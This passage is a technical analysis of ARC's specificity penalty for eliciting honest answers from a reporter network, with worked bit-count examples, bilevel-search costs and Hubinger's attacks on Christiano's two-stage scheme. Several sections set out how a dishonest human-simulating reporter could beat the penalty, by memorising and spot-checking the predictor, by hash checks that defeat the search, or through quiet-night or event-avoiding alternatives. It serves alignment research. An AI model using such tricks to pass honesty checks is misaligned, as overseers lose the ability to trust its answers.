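To make a forecast, a program draws a z from the prediction network and passes it to the observation network. The posterior network only matters when the whole video is available, as it is in training. The training loss is

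predictor loss = KL(posterior ‖ prediction) − log p(second part | z).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The first term is small when the prediction network's distribution over z is close to the posterior network's. The second is small when the real video is probable given z. The standard version of this loss samples z from the posterior network. ARC's pseudocode samples it from the prediction network, which looks like a slip, since ARC describes the loss as the standard one. The penalty works the same way in either case.

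The reporter receives a question and z, but no video. The human simulator can still work because it can recover the video from z, as the observation network does. In an ordinary training step, a human looks at a real example and asks a question that seems to have an unambiguous answer. The program draws z from the posterior network, the reporter answers, and the human gives a good answer a score of 0 and a bad one a positive score. ARC then adds λ times the penalty to this score, with λ set to 0.1 in the pseudocode.

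### Scoring a reporter on imagined videos

The ordinary score uses real videos, so it shows only how well a reporter does with a predictor that can describe them. The penalty also has to cover predictors that forecast something quite different. ARC's *consistency function* therefore tests a reporter on whatever a given predictor imagines:

1. Take the first part of a video and the actions from a real example, and throw away the second part.
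2. Draw z from the prediction network.
3. Draw an imagined second part from the observation network.
4. Let a human watch the result and pose a question about it.
5. Give the question and z to the reporter, and let the human score the answer.

Despite its name, the function returns a larger number when the reporter and the predictor are less consistent with each other, so its value is better called the inconsistency. The five steps never compare the imagined video with a real one, so even a predictor that forecasts nonsense can have an inconsistency of zero.

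### A search in place of a count

ARC measures how hard it is to find a predictor consistent with a reporter instead of counting all such predictors, since one is easier to find when there are more of them. Suppose that one predictor in 2ˢ is consistent with a reporter. Then about 2ˡ⁻ˢ of the 2ˡ descriptions of length l are consistent with it. This number is less than one until l reaches s, so the shortest consistent predictor is probably about s bits long. Its length estimates the reporter's saving, and subtracting it from the length of the real predictor gives an estimate of log₂ N.

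In the eight-slot example, this gives the two-question translator the same 4.6 bits as the count, because the shortest working predictor has to fix only the two slots the translator reads.

The estimate assumes that working predictors are about as common among short descriptions as among long ones. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* makes a similar simplification in analysing Christiano's 2021 proposal, assuming that the simplest consistent model has nearly all the combined probability of the consistent models. Christiano's objective, in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, integrates the probability over all consistent parameter settings.

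The simplification can overstate a saving. Suppose the shortest predictor that works is 9,500 bits long, and 2⁵⁰⁰ other working predictors are 9,700 bits long. A predictor of length l has a probability of 2⁻ˡ, so the longer ones have a combined probability of 2⁻⁹²⁰⁰. The reporter saves about 9,200 bits, but the search would count 9,500.

### The formula and its signs

ARC measures the size of a network by its squared norm, ‖θ‖², the sum of the squares of its parameters. For a given reporter, the cost of a predictor with parameters θ is

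L(θ) = inconsistency(θ, reporter) + ‖θ‖².

The penalty is then

penalty = L(predictor) − L(alternative) + ‖θ_reporter‖².

The alternative is the predictor with the lowest cost that the search can find. In outline, the program does this:

```
alternative = copy of the real predictor
repeat many times:
    adjust the alternative to lower L(alternative)
penalty = L(predictor) - L(alternative) + size of reporter
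```

The term L(predictor) penalises the size of the real predictor and any implausible answers the reporter gives with it. The predictor's size is the same for every reporter, so it can't favour one over another. It is included so that the difference between the first two terms measures log₂ N.

Subtracting L(alternative) rewards reporters that need specific structure in the predictor. If a reporter works with almost any predictor, the search can shrink the alternative to almost nothing, which leaves little to subtract. The alternative stays large when the reporter needs detailed structure, because it has to keep that structure for the reporter to work, and the subtraction is then large too. The last term penalises the reporter's own size.

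The search starts from the real predictor and never increases L, so L(alternative) can't exceed L(predictor). The difference is therefore never negative, and neither is log₂ N. The alternative doesn't have to forecast real videos, because L has no term for forecasting.

Measured in bits, the running example gives these figures, assuming that both reporters are fully consistent with the real predictor:

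| | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| L(predictor) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| L(alternative) | 9,500 | 0 |
| Difference | 990,500 | 1,000,000 |
| Size of reporter | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Penalty | 1,000,500 | 1,001,000 |

The translator's penalty is 500 bits lower, as it was when the penalty used a count. If both reporters have an answer loss of zero and λ is 0.1, the total loss is 100,050 for the translator and 100,100 for the other reporter.

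### Making the units match

A squared norm is not a number of bits. In *A problem and three ideas*, a discussion of Christiano's 2021 proposal, one reader objected that its objective added distances between parameters to log probabilities, as if they had the same units. Another replied that penalising the squared norm is equivalent to assuming that the parameters come from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. If the curve is centred on zero and has standard deviation σ, the corresponding number of bits is

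bits = ‖θ‖² / (2σ² ln 2) + constant.

A parameter two standard deviations from zero therefore takes 2.9 more bits to encode than a parameter at zero. The real predictor and the alternative have the same number of parameters, so the constant is the same for both and cancels when one bit count is subtracted from the other.

The formula gives the squared norms of the reporter and the predictor the same weight, which is right only if the same σ suits both networks. If the reporter's parameters typically spread twice as widely, the formula gives each of the reporter's bits four times the weight it should, when a bit is supposed to count equally in both networks. ARC warns that the squared norm is probably not the most realistic measure of complexity and needs care with the network's architecture. In many networks, for example, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's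 by ten changes the squared norm but leaves every output the same.

The inconsistency also needs a conversion factor. Christiano's 2021 objective multiplies the disagreement between its two heads by a large constant, but ARC's pseudocode adds the inconsistency to the squared norm unweighted. Suppose that each implausible answer scores 1, and that the translator answers one question in ten implausibly when it reads an alternative whose parameters are all zero. That alternative's total is only 0.1, so the search selects it over the consistent one, whose total is 9,500. The translator then saves a tenth of a bit, its penalty is almost 1,010,000, and training favours the simulator.

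The program has to multiply the inconsistency by more than 95,000 to make the search choose the consistent alternative. But the same factor applies to the real predictor. If one in a hundred of the translator's answers looks implausible with that predictor, and the alternative avoids the fault, the translator's penalty rises by at least 950 bits, nearly twice its lead.

### Updating the reporter

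Training changes the reporter a little at a time, in the direction that lowers its loss. During each update, the program can treat the best alternative as fixed. It doesn't need to work out how the alternative would shift as the reporter changes, which would take a lot of computation because it involves second derivatives. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain why in *BOME! Bilevel Optimization Made Easy*. They study bilevel optimisation, in which one minimisation contains another, and their method relies on the same kind of gap, a loss minus the lowest value it can reach. By a result called Danskin's theorem, the slope of that lowest value doesn't depend on how the location of the minimum moves.

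With the alternative fixed, the penalty makes the reporter's parameters smaller and its answers more plausible with the real predictor and less plausible with the alternative. Meanwhile, the search changes the alternative to make the same answers plausible again. The two updates work against each other, as in a generative adversarial network, where one network learns to produce fake images while another learns to tell them from real ones.

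Christiano used this comparison in 2021 to argue that the two minimisations can run side by side. The best setting of the inner parameters changes slowly as the outer ones change, so a program can take turns between them instead of starting the inner search again each time. ARC makes the same suggestion for the specificity penalty. The program would keep one alternative throughout training, and each round would have three updates:

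1. Update the real predictor to improve its forecasts.
2. Update the alternative to lower L(alternative).
3. Update the reporter to lower its answer loss plus λ times the penalty.

ARC says keeping the same alternative also matters for correctness, because a reporter could otherwise lower its penalty by making the search too hard. The penalty should not change the real predictor either. Christiano warned of a related problem in his earlier proposal, where training could make the two heads agree by simplifying the modelled world until every question had a simple answer.

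### How good the search has to be

A search that stops too early leaves L(alternative) too high, which makes the penalty too low. This matters most for the human simulator, whose best alternative is tiny. If the search stops at an alternative of 2,000 bits, the simulator's penalty is 1,000,000 − 2,000 + 1,000 = 999,000, which is lower than the translator's 1,000,500. If the search for the translator's alternative is exact, the simulator gets the lower penalty whenever the search leaves it an alternative longer than 500 bits, so the search must remove more than 99.95 per cent of a million-bit predictor.

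Ye and colleagues take ten inner steps by default, starting from the current parameters. They prove that the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, but the proof assumes that the inner problem has a single minimum that gradient descent approaches quickly. A neural network can have many local minima, and a search that starts at the real predictor may settle in one that is far from the alternative predictor that minimises the inner objective.

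Faced with a similar difficulty, Christiano proposed compressing each small training step instead of the whole model at once, so that the search has to cover only parameters near the current ones. The program updates the second-stage parameters as usual and adjusts the first-stage ones so that the two heads disagree as little as possible after the update compared with before it. ARC expects that a real algorithm for the specificity penalty would also measure how much the reporter compresses each step. The reporter would then be rewarded when a step that improves the predictor's forecasts also makes the predictor more consistent with the reporter. ARC's pseudocode doesn't do this, and the figures in the running example are for compressing the whole predictor.

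### What the search costs

The alternative is a second network as large as the predictor, so the program has to store the reporter and two predictors. *Beyond Value Functions* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) lists the same requirement, one set of outer parameters and two sets of inner ones, for an established method that uses such a gap. Computation per round grows in proportion to the number of inner steps. *Efficient Penalty-Based Bilevel Methods* (2025) describes an algorithm that needs only one inner update per round and tests it on fine-tuning language models.

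*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that training with an inner search can be run on fairly large networks. Using a method inspired by Ye and colleagues, they fine-tuned four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to make them less overconfident. Their program computes the training loss, takes several inner steps, and subtracts the loss it reaches. But the outer parameters are only a pair of adjustments for each token in the model's vocabulary, whereas ARC's method has to train a whole reporter. Their inner search is also much easier than stripping a predictor down to almost nothing, so the result is better evidence of how much computation such a search needs than of how accurate it is.

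Jiang and colleagues save more computation by leaving out the inner search that finds the lowest value of the inner loss. On a language model with 3 billion parameters, their shortcut trained faster than the method of Ye and colleagues and reached lower losses. But they also give a simple example where it fails. The outer loss is x² + 10y, and the inner loss, (y − x + 1)², forces y to equal x − 1. The correct answer is x = −5, but the shortcut gives x = 0. For the specificity penalty, the shortcut would remove L(alternative), the only term that rewards a reporter for being specific. That would leave an ordinary penalty on the reporter's size, with a check that its answers look plausible.

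Human judgement may cost more than computation. Each update to the reporter needs scores for at least three answers, about a real video, a video from the real predictor and a video from the alternative. A million rounds with one example each would therefore take at least three million scores. Gradient descent also depends on how a score would change if the answer changed slightly. People can't easily supply this, so a model trained to predict their scores would have to replace them. That model would need to score answers about the alternative's videos accurately, but these videos may look less and less like its training data as the search strips the alternative down.

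## What goes wrong when “works with a predictor” is made precise?

ARC's pseudocode replaces a count of predictors with a search for the smallest one that works with the reporter. The search may find a tiny predictor that passes ARC's test for a reason nobody intended, or it may miss a tiny predictor that exists.

### A predictor that expects nothing to happen

The test scores a reporter only on videos that the alternative predictor generates, so an alternative can pass by generating the same uneventful video every time, in which the diamond sits on its pedestal, the door stays shut and nobody comes in. A translator that looks for the diamond in one particular slot will then work if that slot always holds "yes", so a constant is enough. ARC warns that the simplest consistent predictor may be one that predicts with certainty that nothing interesting is happening.

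Such a predictor removes the translator's advantage. In the running example, the translator wins only because its alternative has to keep 9,500 bits of structure. If 200 bits are enough for an alternative that always predicts a quiet night, the translator's total becomes 1,000,000 − 200 + 10,000 = 1,009,800, and the simulator wins with 1,001,000. The list of 720 rearranged predictors avoided the problem only because every predictor on it forecast the same videos as the real one.

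ARC's remedy is to test conditional probabilities as well as single answers. It gives no procedure for the specificity penalty, but a program could run the test like this:

1. Collect real first parts of videos that share a feature, such as someone forcing the door.
2. Have the predictor imagine many continuations of each.
3. Ask the reporter the same question about every continuation, such as "Is the diamond in the room?", and tally the answers.
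4. Compare the tally with the share that a human would expect.

If a human expects the diamond to disappear in about 30 per cent of break-ins, the quiet-night predictor fails because the diamond never disappears in its videos. An alternative that passes must include thefts in its videos, and the translator's answers must look right for those videos too. The slot that the translator reads must therefore track the diamond again, which restores the alternative's structure.

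Only some beliefs are useful for this. ARC's example is that objects tend to stay where they are, so a human has a view about how likely a block is to be in the same place a moment later. The quiet-night predictor passes that test because nothing in its videos moves. A belief that dropped objects usually fall can't rule it out, because nobody in its videos drops anything and a conditional probability is undefined when the condition never occurs. The safest conditions are features of the real first part of the video or of the planned actions, which the alternative predictor cannot change.

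Human mistakes make the test harder to define. ARC describes a feature of an action plan that looks innocuous, such as repeated access to one location in the computer's memory, but is the first step in corrupting the camera. When a plan has this feature, the predictor assigns a 49 per cent chance to tampering. A human who notices the feature but doesn't understand it assigns a 1 per cent chance. An honest reporter would report tampering in about half of these cases, so a test that required its reports to match the human's figure would penalise it where the predictor's estimate is better informed than the human's.

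A looser test could accept any figure between 0 and 60 per cent. The honest reporter would pass, but so would an alternative in which nobody ever tampers with anything. ARC suggests other weak conditions, such as that an event is more likely when some condition holds than when it doesn't, or that two events are nearly independent. Each of these tolerates some human error but lets through some predictors that a stricter test would exclude.

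The people running the test must also choose which inputs to average over, and ARC is unsure whether consistency should be about probabilities at all. It leaves the definition open because it doesn't think the lack of a precise one is what holds the approach back. ARC says it wouldn't know how to build a working algorithm even with a simple test that the honest reporter passed exactly.

### How much each predictor should count

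Parameters vary continuously, so counting predictors means deciding how much weight to give each region of parameter space. ARC's squared norm implies a Gaussian distribution over parameters, but the argument for the penalty requires description length, which is a related but different measure.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a connection for networks that apply the same layers in a loop and store each weight with fixed precision. Let K be the length of the shortest program for a function, and let δ be the smallest step between weight values. As K grows, the smallest squared norm of any such network that computes the function approaches

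δ² × K / log₂ K.

The logarithm appears because these networks store most of their information in which weights are non-zero, and specifying one position among k takes about log₂ k bits. Each non-zero weight therefore holds more information in a larger network. By this formula, a non-zero weight holds about 20 bits in a network whose function takes a million bits to describe, and about 13 bits in one whose function takes 10,000.

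This supports ARC's use of the norm as a rough guide to complexity, but it conflicts with the rule that a bit must count equally in the reporter and the predictor. In units of δ², a separate simulator of 1,000 bits has a norm of about 100, but adding 1,000 bits to a network that already holds a million raises its norm by only about 47. A model of the human therefore adds about half as much to the norm if the simulator has memorised the whole predictor, whereas memorising made no difference to the penalty when lengths were in bits.

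The formula also holds only in the limit. The translator's lead in the running example is 500 bits out of a million, or 0.05 per cent, and knowing that a ratio approaches 1 doesn't tell us about differences that small in a network of a given size. Musat proves the result for the smallest network that computes a function, so it doesn't apply to every network that gradient descent might reach.

Even an exact minimum would not be a count of the predictors a reporter works with. Musat asks whether drawing random weights gives simple programs a high probability and complicated ones a low probability, as a measure based on description length would. The results for looped networks are discouraging when each weight is drawn independently and the networks grow. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with a small norm become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost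 every network produces no output. Musat calls these results partial and notes that earlier work on networks without loops was more positive.

A program could instead estimate the count directly. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates how much of parameter space behaves like a given network. Starting from the trained parameters, the program picks a random direction and finds how far it can move before the network's behaviour changes by a set amount. It repeats this in many directions and combines the distances into a volume, weighted by the distribution used to initialise the parameters before training. The negative logarithm of this volume is a description length.

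The method allows different definitions of behaviour, so it could be adapted to the specificity penalty. The program would measure the region around the real predictor in which the reporter's answers stay plausible. If that region has probability V, the reporter saves −log₂ V bits. Unlike ARC's search, this counts all the predictors in the region, so a large number of slightly longer predictors would contribute.

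Scherlis and Belrose have some evidence that their volumes track complexity. The volume shrank as a language model trained, and an image classifier deliberately trained to generalise badly had a smaller volume than a normal one. But the method isn't precise enough for this purpose. They estimate the chance of drawing a 31-million-parameter language model at random as 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million, which corresponds to a description length of about 1.2 billion bits. They don't know how accurate such estimates are. The simplest version of the method samples random directions, which usually miss the few long, flat ones that contain most of the volume, so it typically underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. They reduce this error by favouring flat directions, using information that common training algorithms already collect.

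The region also includes only networks that can be reached from the real predictor in a straight line without leaving the region. ARC's translator that checks whether two nodes are equal, for example, works just as well if the nodes swap places. But halfway along the line to the swapped version, each node could hold the same blend of both values, and the translator would report them equal every time. The straight-line rule then excludes the swapped version. In the eight-slot example, the method would find 24 of the 48 predictors that such a translator works with, and overstate the translator's saving by one bit. Nobody knows how many bits the error would be in a large network.

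### A reporter that makes the search fail

A search that stops too early makes the reporter look more specific than it is, so training can lower the penalty by producing a reporter that makes the search harder.

Suppose the predictor keeps a fixed 5,000-bit map of the building in its latent state. A dishonest reporter could pass the map through a hash function, which gives an unrelated result if its input changes at all. The reporter simulates a human if the first 40 bits of the result match a stored value, and otherwise gives nonsense answers. One possible map in 2⁴⁰ would match, so this check saves 40 bits if counted correctly.

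Gradient descent can't find the other maps that match. It works by following slopes, and the output of a hash function gives it no slope to follow. The search therefore has to leave the real map in place, and the reporter gets credit for 5,000 bits. If the hash function and the stored value add 1,000 bits to the reporter, the totals are:

| Reporter | Length | Saving by count | Total by count | Saving by search | Total by search |
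|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 10,000 | 9,500 | 1,000,500 | 9,500 | 1,000,500 |
| Simulator | 1,000 | 0 | 1,001,000 | 0 | 1,001,000 |
| Simulator with hash check | 2,000 | 40 | 1,001,960 | 5,000 | 997,000 |

The hash check makes the simulator score slightly worse if the penalty counts the predictors a reporter works with, but makes it win if the penalty relies on searching for them. Gradient descent probably wouldn't find a hash function while training a reporter, but under ARC's rules a failure doesn't have to be likely to matter. A reporter whose answers change abruptly as the alternative predictor changes would cause a milder form of the same problem.

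Keeping one alternative predictor throughout training, as ARC suggests, helps only if gradient descent can repair that predictor after each small change to the reporter, and a hash check prevents this.

Christiano and later ARC proposed measuring how much the reporter compresses each training step, which would avoid the long search. Christiano thought what mattered was how well the first stage explained the path training actually took, and he expected algorithms based on single steps to be much more robust.

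Neither he nor ARC gives a formula for the bits saved, but a simple one shows how the idea could work. Suppose a training step changes the predictor's d parameters, and let φ be the angle between that step and the direction that would reduce inconsistency fastest. For random steps of the same length, the quantity

z = √d × cos φ

follows a standard bell curve when d is large. The share of random steps that would reduce inconsistency at least as much as the real step is the area of the curve beyond z, and the bits saved are the negative base-2 logarithm of that area. A z of 3 saves about 9.5 bits and a z of 10 saves about 77. In a predictor with a million parameters, a z of 10 requires an angle of 89.4 degrees, barely less than a right angle, so even a slight tendency for better forecasts to suit the reporter would be worth many bits.

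The plain human simulator would earn nothing, because nearly every training step leaves it equally consistent. The hash check would earn nothing either, because a step that leaves the map alone doesn't affect the check, and a step that changes the map makes the check fail, so the reporter starts to give nonsense answers. The method never looks for a distant alternative, so the hash check has no search to obstruct.

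Summing the bits saved over training steps loses the original justification for the penalty. The sum can differ from the number of bits saved in describing the finished predictor, because training can move a parameter one way and later move it back. A reporter that explained both movements would get credit twice. The argument for a weight of 1 compared two complete descriptions, so it doesn't apply when the reporter's length is weighed against a sum over steps.

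### Attacks on the two-stage scheme

Evan Hubinger, who worked with Christiano on the 2021 two-stage scheme, lists several ways to defeat it in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. The scheme first specifies the honest and dishonest heads, then fills in the rest of the network on the condition that the heads agree. In Hubinger's more general description, one head answers questions and another reports whether a check has passed. The first stage specifies the check, and the second stage must satisfy it.

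The scheme penalises a network for the bits that state the check, but not for whatever the check determines in the second stage. Christiano wanted the check to be that the translator and the simulator agree, but a dishonest network can use a different check that saves more bits.

Neither Hubinger nor ARC works out which of these attacks also defeat the specificity penalty, so the judgements here on that point are inferences from the differences between the two schemes.

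#### Bit-splitting

Christiano's accounting works only if the network puts the description of language in the first stage and the humans in the second. Specifying that division may take bits, which the accounting leaves out. A squared norm makes this worse because it favours spreading every computation over both stages. A single weight of 2 adds 4 to the penalty, whereas two weights of 1 that do the same job add only 2. Christiano doubted his formulation for this reason. Hubinger suggests an architecture in which each stage can be any size, with a penalty proportional to that size.

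This attack mostly doesn't carry over. The reporter and the predictor are separate networks with separate jobs, and the predictor learns from its own forecasting loss, so training can't choose how to divide the work between them.

#### Composition

A dishonest network can put its entire world model in the second stage and check that the model's conclusions don't contradict one another. This short check may save a great many bits. The honest network can use the same check and add the agreement check, but the savings from the two checks may overlap. If consistency already determines much of how the simulated humans use language, the agreement check adds less than the 10,000 bits that the translator needs to recover. Hubinger proposes several rounds of conditioning, so that the network satisfies the contradiction check before it specifies the translator, but says the idea still needs work.

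Composition does carry over, and ARC's own remedy for the quiet-night predictor gives an example. Suppose the conditional-probability tests force every alternative to use 2,000 bits to generate realistic videos. The simulator saves those 2,000 bits, since it infers its answers from the videos. The translator saves 2,000 + 9,500 bits, minus the bits for any structure that serves both purposes. An alternative that generates realistic videos of thefts probably has to track the diamond already, so some overlap is likely. If the overlap exceeds 500 bits, the proposal favours the simulator.

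A reporter can also add checks and give nonsense answers whenever one fails. If the predictor's length is the length of its shortest description, such a check can't save many more bits than it takes to state. But a real predictor has to run quickly, and its size in parameters may be far greater than its shortest description. A short check could then save far more bits than it uses.

#### Dataset conditioning

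The check can also use the training data, for example by requiring the network to predict the second half of every training example from the first half. This requirement takes few bits to state, but meeting it takes most of a world model, probably including everything about natural language. The agreement check then can't save any more bits. Hubinger considers this probably the most damaging attack on Christiano's original version.

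The proposed fix is to apply the check to all possible inputs instead of the training set. To exploit the data, a dishonest network would then need to recognise real inputs, which should take about as many bits as a world model. An exception arises if the data contains documents with digital signatures, because the check can then require accurate prediction only for inputs with a valid signature, which is easy to test. The program that searches for inputs on which the check fails could find signed documents in the dataset but couldn't forge new ones. Keeping the dataset away from that program would solve the problem, but Hubinger worries that this might make the method impossible to implement.

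ARC's consistency function largely avoids the attack because it tests reporters on imagined videos, so the alternative predictor never has to predict what really happened. But it still receives the real first parts of videos and real actions, and questions about them could force it to represent real scenes accurately. That would raise the saving for both reporters, with the same danger of overlap as before.

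#### Understandability checking

If the check covers all possible inputs, it can't require the heads to agree on every one, because humans get some questions wrong. The network has to test whether a human *should* understand the question, since testing whether the human *does* understand it would excuse every disagreement. Specifying what a human should understand takes an unknown number of extra bits. Hubinger has no solution but thinks this problem is the most likely to turn out harmless, because a simple test ought to exist.

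A reader asked in the comments why a network wouldn't use a check that always passes, since one takes almost no bits. Hubinger answered that such a network saves nothing in the second stage and is the dishonest model that the scheme is meant to beat. The honest network wins only if agreement saves more than the combined length of the translator and the understandability test. The reader didn't see why that should be true and left the question open.

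With the specificity penalty, the human outside the network chooses questions that seem to have clear answers, so the reporter needs no bits for this. The difficulty reappears in the conditional-probability tests, where someone has to decide which human beliefs are reliable enough to enforce.

Another reader doubted that an honest head has a single right answer to match. An open question has many true answers, and choosing among them depends on what the person asking cares about. Christiano replied that the constraint should be softer, requiring only that the honest head's answers look plausible to the other head. ARC's test has this softer form, with a human as the judge. Christiano added that other problems would very likely make the whole family of approaches fail and deserved attention first.

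#### Event avoidance

As Christiano warned, the network can pass the check more easily by simplifying the simulated world. Hubinger's example is a human who lives for a million years. Predicting what such a person would say could take many bits, but a small change to the simulated humans could ensure that nobody chooses to live that long. The network then wouldn't have to describe how such people behave. The change doesn't hurt performance on the training data, because nobody in the data is a million years old.

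Christiano's remedy was to treat the honest head as fixed when training adjusts the network to make the heads agree. This made the algorithm seem more likely to work, but he was uneasy because it also made the algorithm harder to reason about as a whole. Hubinger found a version that can be analysed as a way of drawing networks at random, and calculated that it favours the intended network by a factor of two over one that avoids events. Avoiding some events may save enough to overcome that advantage. Hubinger suspected that repeating the procedure could make the factor as large as needed, but had not done the analysis.

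This attack carries over almost unchanged, except that the alternative predictor avoids the events instead of the real one. The quiet-night predictor is the extreme case. The real predictor can't simplify its world, because it has to forecast real videos and the penalty shouldn't change it. The alternative doesn't have to forecast real videos, and every event it avoids makes it smaller and reduces the translator's saving. Milder cases may be harder to catch than the quiet night. For example, an alternative could include ordinary thefts at the right rate and leave out only events so rare that the human has no firm belief about them.

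#### Humans with rocks for brains

When the check applies only to questions that a human should understand, the second stage can include a simulated human who understands nothing. No question then counts, and the check passes without saving any bits. This human doesn't fit the training data, which contains real people's answers, but Hubinger describes a variant that does. In it, the simulated human is detailed enough for questions about people and understands nothing about anything else. This variant appears fatal to the version of Christiano's scheme that ignores the dataset, just as dataset conditioning appears fatal to the original. The suggested repair is to define a set of basic facts on which a human should always be right, without referring to the simulated human.

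The alternative predictor can't replace the human in ARC's penalty, because the judge is a real person or a fixed model of one. But it can predict videos that give the judge no evidence. If every continuation is a black screen, the translator can answer "yes" or "no" to any question about the diamond, and neither answer looks wrong. Human beliefs would help here. People believe that cameras rarely go dark for no reason, so a conditional-probability test could penalise an alternative whose cameras always do. An alternative that blacks out the screen only during a break-in would be harder to rule out, because a competent thief might do the same.

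## Can a dishonest reporter tie itself to one predictor?

A perfect definition of "works with a predictor" and an exact count would still not rule out ARC's main counterexample, the human simulator that memorises the real predictor and answers nonsense with any other. This *checking simulator* works with one predictor, so its log₂ N is zero, the best possible score. The direct translator can match that score but will usually do worse. In the eight-slot example, the translator that answers two questions works with 24 of the 720 predictors, while a simulator that recognised the real order of the hidden facts and answered nonsense to every other order would work with one. Only the computation needed for the check can lead training to select the translator instead.

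### What the check costs

ARC doesn't explain how a reporter could recognise a predictor. One way is to check the latent state, which holds the values of the predictor's nodes. A reporter that has memorised the predictor's net can pick a node, calculate what its value should be from the nodes it depends on, and compare that with the value in the latent state. If the two disagree, the reporter answers nonsense.

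Checking every node would be slow, but Christiano and colleagues point out that one random check before each question is enough. With the wrong predictor, some answers will then be nonsense, and extra checks make this more frequent. If another predictor differs at one node in ten, a single check catches it on 10 per cent of questions, and 20 checks catch it on 88 per cent. The translator can be less sensitive than these checks. If it reads 100 nodes out of 1,000, another predictor can change the other 900 without affecting its answers, whereas random checks eventually reach all 1,000.

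Adding the specificity term to a penalty on running time doesn't stop the checking simulator when the predictor is large. The spot checks take almost no time and the penalty doesn't count memorised bits, so the checking simulator gets a perfect specificity score while running only slightly longer than a plain human simulator.

Description length includes memorised bits, so the checking simulator's total is p + h, the same as the plain simulator's. In the running example, with a million-bit predictor, both totals are 500 bits higher than the translator's.

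The result changes when the predictor is short, because the translator can't save more bits than the predictor contains. Suppose the predictor takes 5,000 bits, the translator 10,000 and the simulator 1,000. Even if the translator determines the predictor completely, its total is at least 10,000 bits. The checking simulator's total is only 6,000, made up of its own 1,000 bits and the 5,000 bits of the predictor it stores. In the table, the translator stays at 10,000 bits and the simulator at 1,000, while the predictor's length varies.

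| Length of predictor | Lowest possible total for the translator | Total for either simulator | Share of the predictor's bits the translator must save to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 180% (impossible) |
| 9,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| 9,500 | 10,000 | 10,500 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 101,000 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 0.9% |

The translator is 9,000 bits longer than the simulator, so it always needs to save that many. That is a tiny part of a million-bit predictor but more than the whole of a 5,000-bit one. Christiano and colleagues say the failure isn't surprising, since a simple predictor leaves little for the translator's parameters to help describe. This is why they dismissed the penalty as a solution on its own, though they hoped that a simple predictor might also make the reporter compressible.

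### A few laws and many atoms

A counterexample of this kind needs a predictor that has a short description but requires a long translator. ARC's earlier objection to penalising complexity relied on predictors with enormous numbers of nodes, which might take many bits to describe.

A larger net doesn't have to take much longer to describe, because the same parameters can be used in many parts of it. ARC calls this weight sharing. For example, a low-level model of physics may have a node for every atom at every moment, but all the atoms follow the same few laws. Describing the net then means stating the laws once and giving the number of atoms and moments, so doubling the number of atoms adds about one bit to the description.

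The same reduction doesn't apply to the translator, because the length of its dictionary depends on how atoms make up the things humans have concepts for, whereas the length of the predictor depends mainly on the laws.

Weight sharing also makes the spot checks more effective. A predictor with a slightly different law differs from the real one wherever that law applies, so a random check is much more likely to find the difference than if it were at a single hidden node.

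### Cells, counts and objects

ARC works this out in the Game of Life, where every part of the example is simple enough to program. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell is dead in the next step.

The predictor uses these rules. It starts with a probability distribution over histories of the whole grid, discards the histories that conflict with what the camera has shown, rescales the probabilities of the rest, and forecasts from them. The camera shows only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block.

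The humans in this example have never seen a cell. They have inferred a list of objects from the way the counts change, much as a person infers an apple from a round red blob:

| Object | Live cells | Behaviour | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random | Objects that collide |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still | An Active object, on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | Stays still | An Active object, on 5% of steps |
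| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | An Active object, on 3% of steps |
| C | 6 to 8 | Flickers | An Active object, on 1% of steps |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally | An Active object emits one on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | Moves along a row or column | An Active object emits one on 0.1% of steps |

Active and Stable are catch-all categories for anything confusing. D is the pattern enthusiasts call a glider. To a human it is a count of five that drifts diagonally, but on the grid it is a particular arrangement of five cells.

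People ask questions like "What is the probability that this place contains a D at step 58?" The direct translator looks up the cell pattern for D and adds up the probabilities of the predictor's histories that have that pattern there at step 58. The human simulator turns each history into block counts, works out what a human would infer from the counts, and averages the results.

An earlier, unfinished version, *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, describes a case where the two reporters disagree. In this case, humans distinguish still life, which doesn't change, from "soup", which keeps changing unpredictably. They want to know whether a distant area is empty, so they send a glider through it and see whether the glider comes out. The test is valid only if no soup touches the glider on its way, so they protect its path with thick walls of still life. An adversary then turns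 part of a wall into soup that keeps its own cell count constant, so the wall looks intact.

Suppose the predictor gives this sabotage a probability of 60 per cent, and a human who sees a constant count is 99 per cent sure of still life. When asked for the probability that the wall is still life, the translator answers 40 per cent and the simulator answers 99 per cent. The self-regulating soup has the same effect as the photograph taped over the vault's camera.

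To compare the lengths of the two reporters, ARC treats some parts as adding little length to either, such as getting counts from a history and checking whether a pattern is present. Most of the translator's length then comes from its list of cell patterns, and most of the simulator's comes from the rules in the humans' table. ARC assumes that the table grows more slowly than the list.

A short description can specify a very large net. A cell's next state depends on whether it is alive and how many of its eight neighbours are alive, so 2 × 9 = 18 bits are enough to give the rules. In the earlier version, the grid is a square 10¹⁰ cells wide and a camera takes a picture every 10⁸ steps. Those two numbers take 34 and 27 bits. So 79 bits and a short program describe a net with 10²⁸ nodes between one picture and the next.

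Now suppose that objects A to E are large patterns without any regularity, each filling a square of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. Storing them takes five million bits. The humans' table still has one row for each object, and a number as large as a million takes only 20 bits. If the simulator and the predictor each take 1,000 bits, the simulator's total is 2,000. The translator has to store the patterns, so its total is at least five million, even if it saves all of the predictor's 1,000 bits. The rules of Life take only 18 bits to specify, so the patterns can't reveal more than 18 bits about them.

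Some concepts have short definitions. A still life is a region where no cell changes, so a translator could answer the question about the wall with a very short rule. ARC's argument works only if at least some questions are about objects whose patterns have no such rule.

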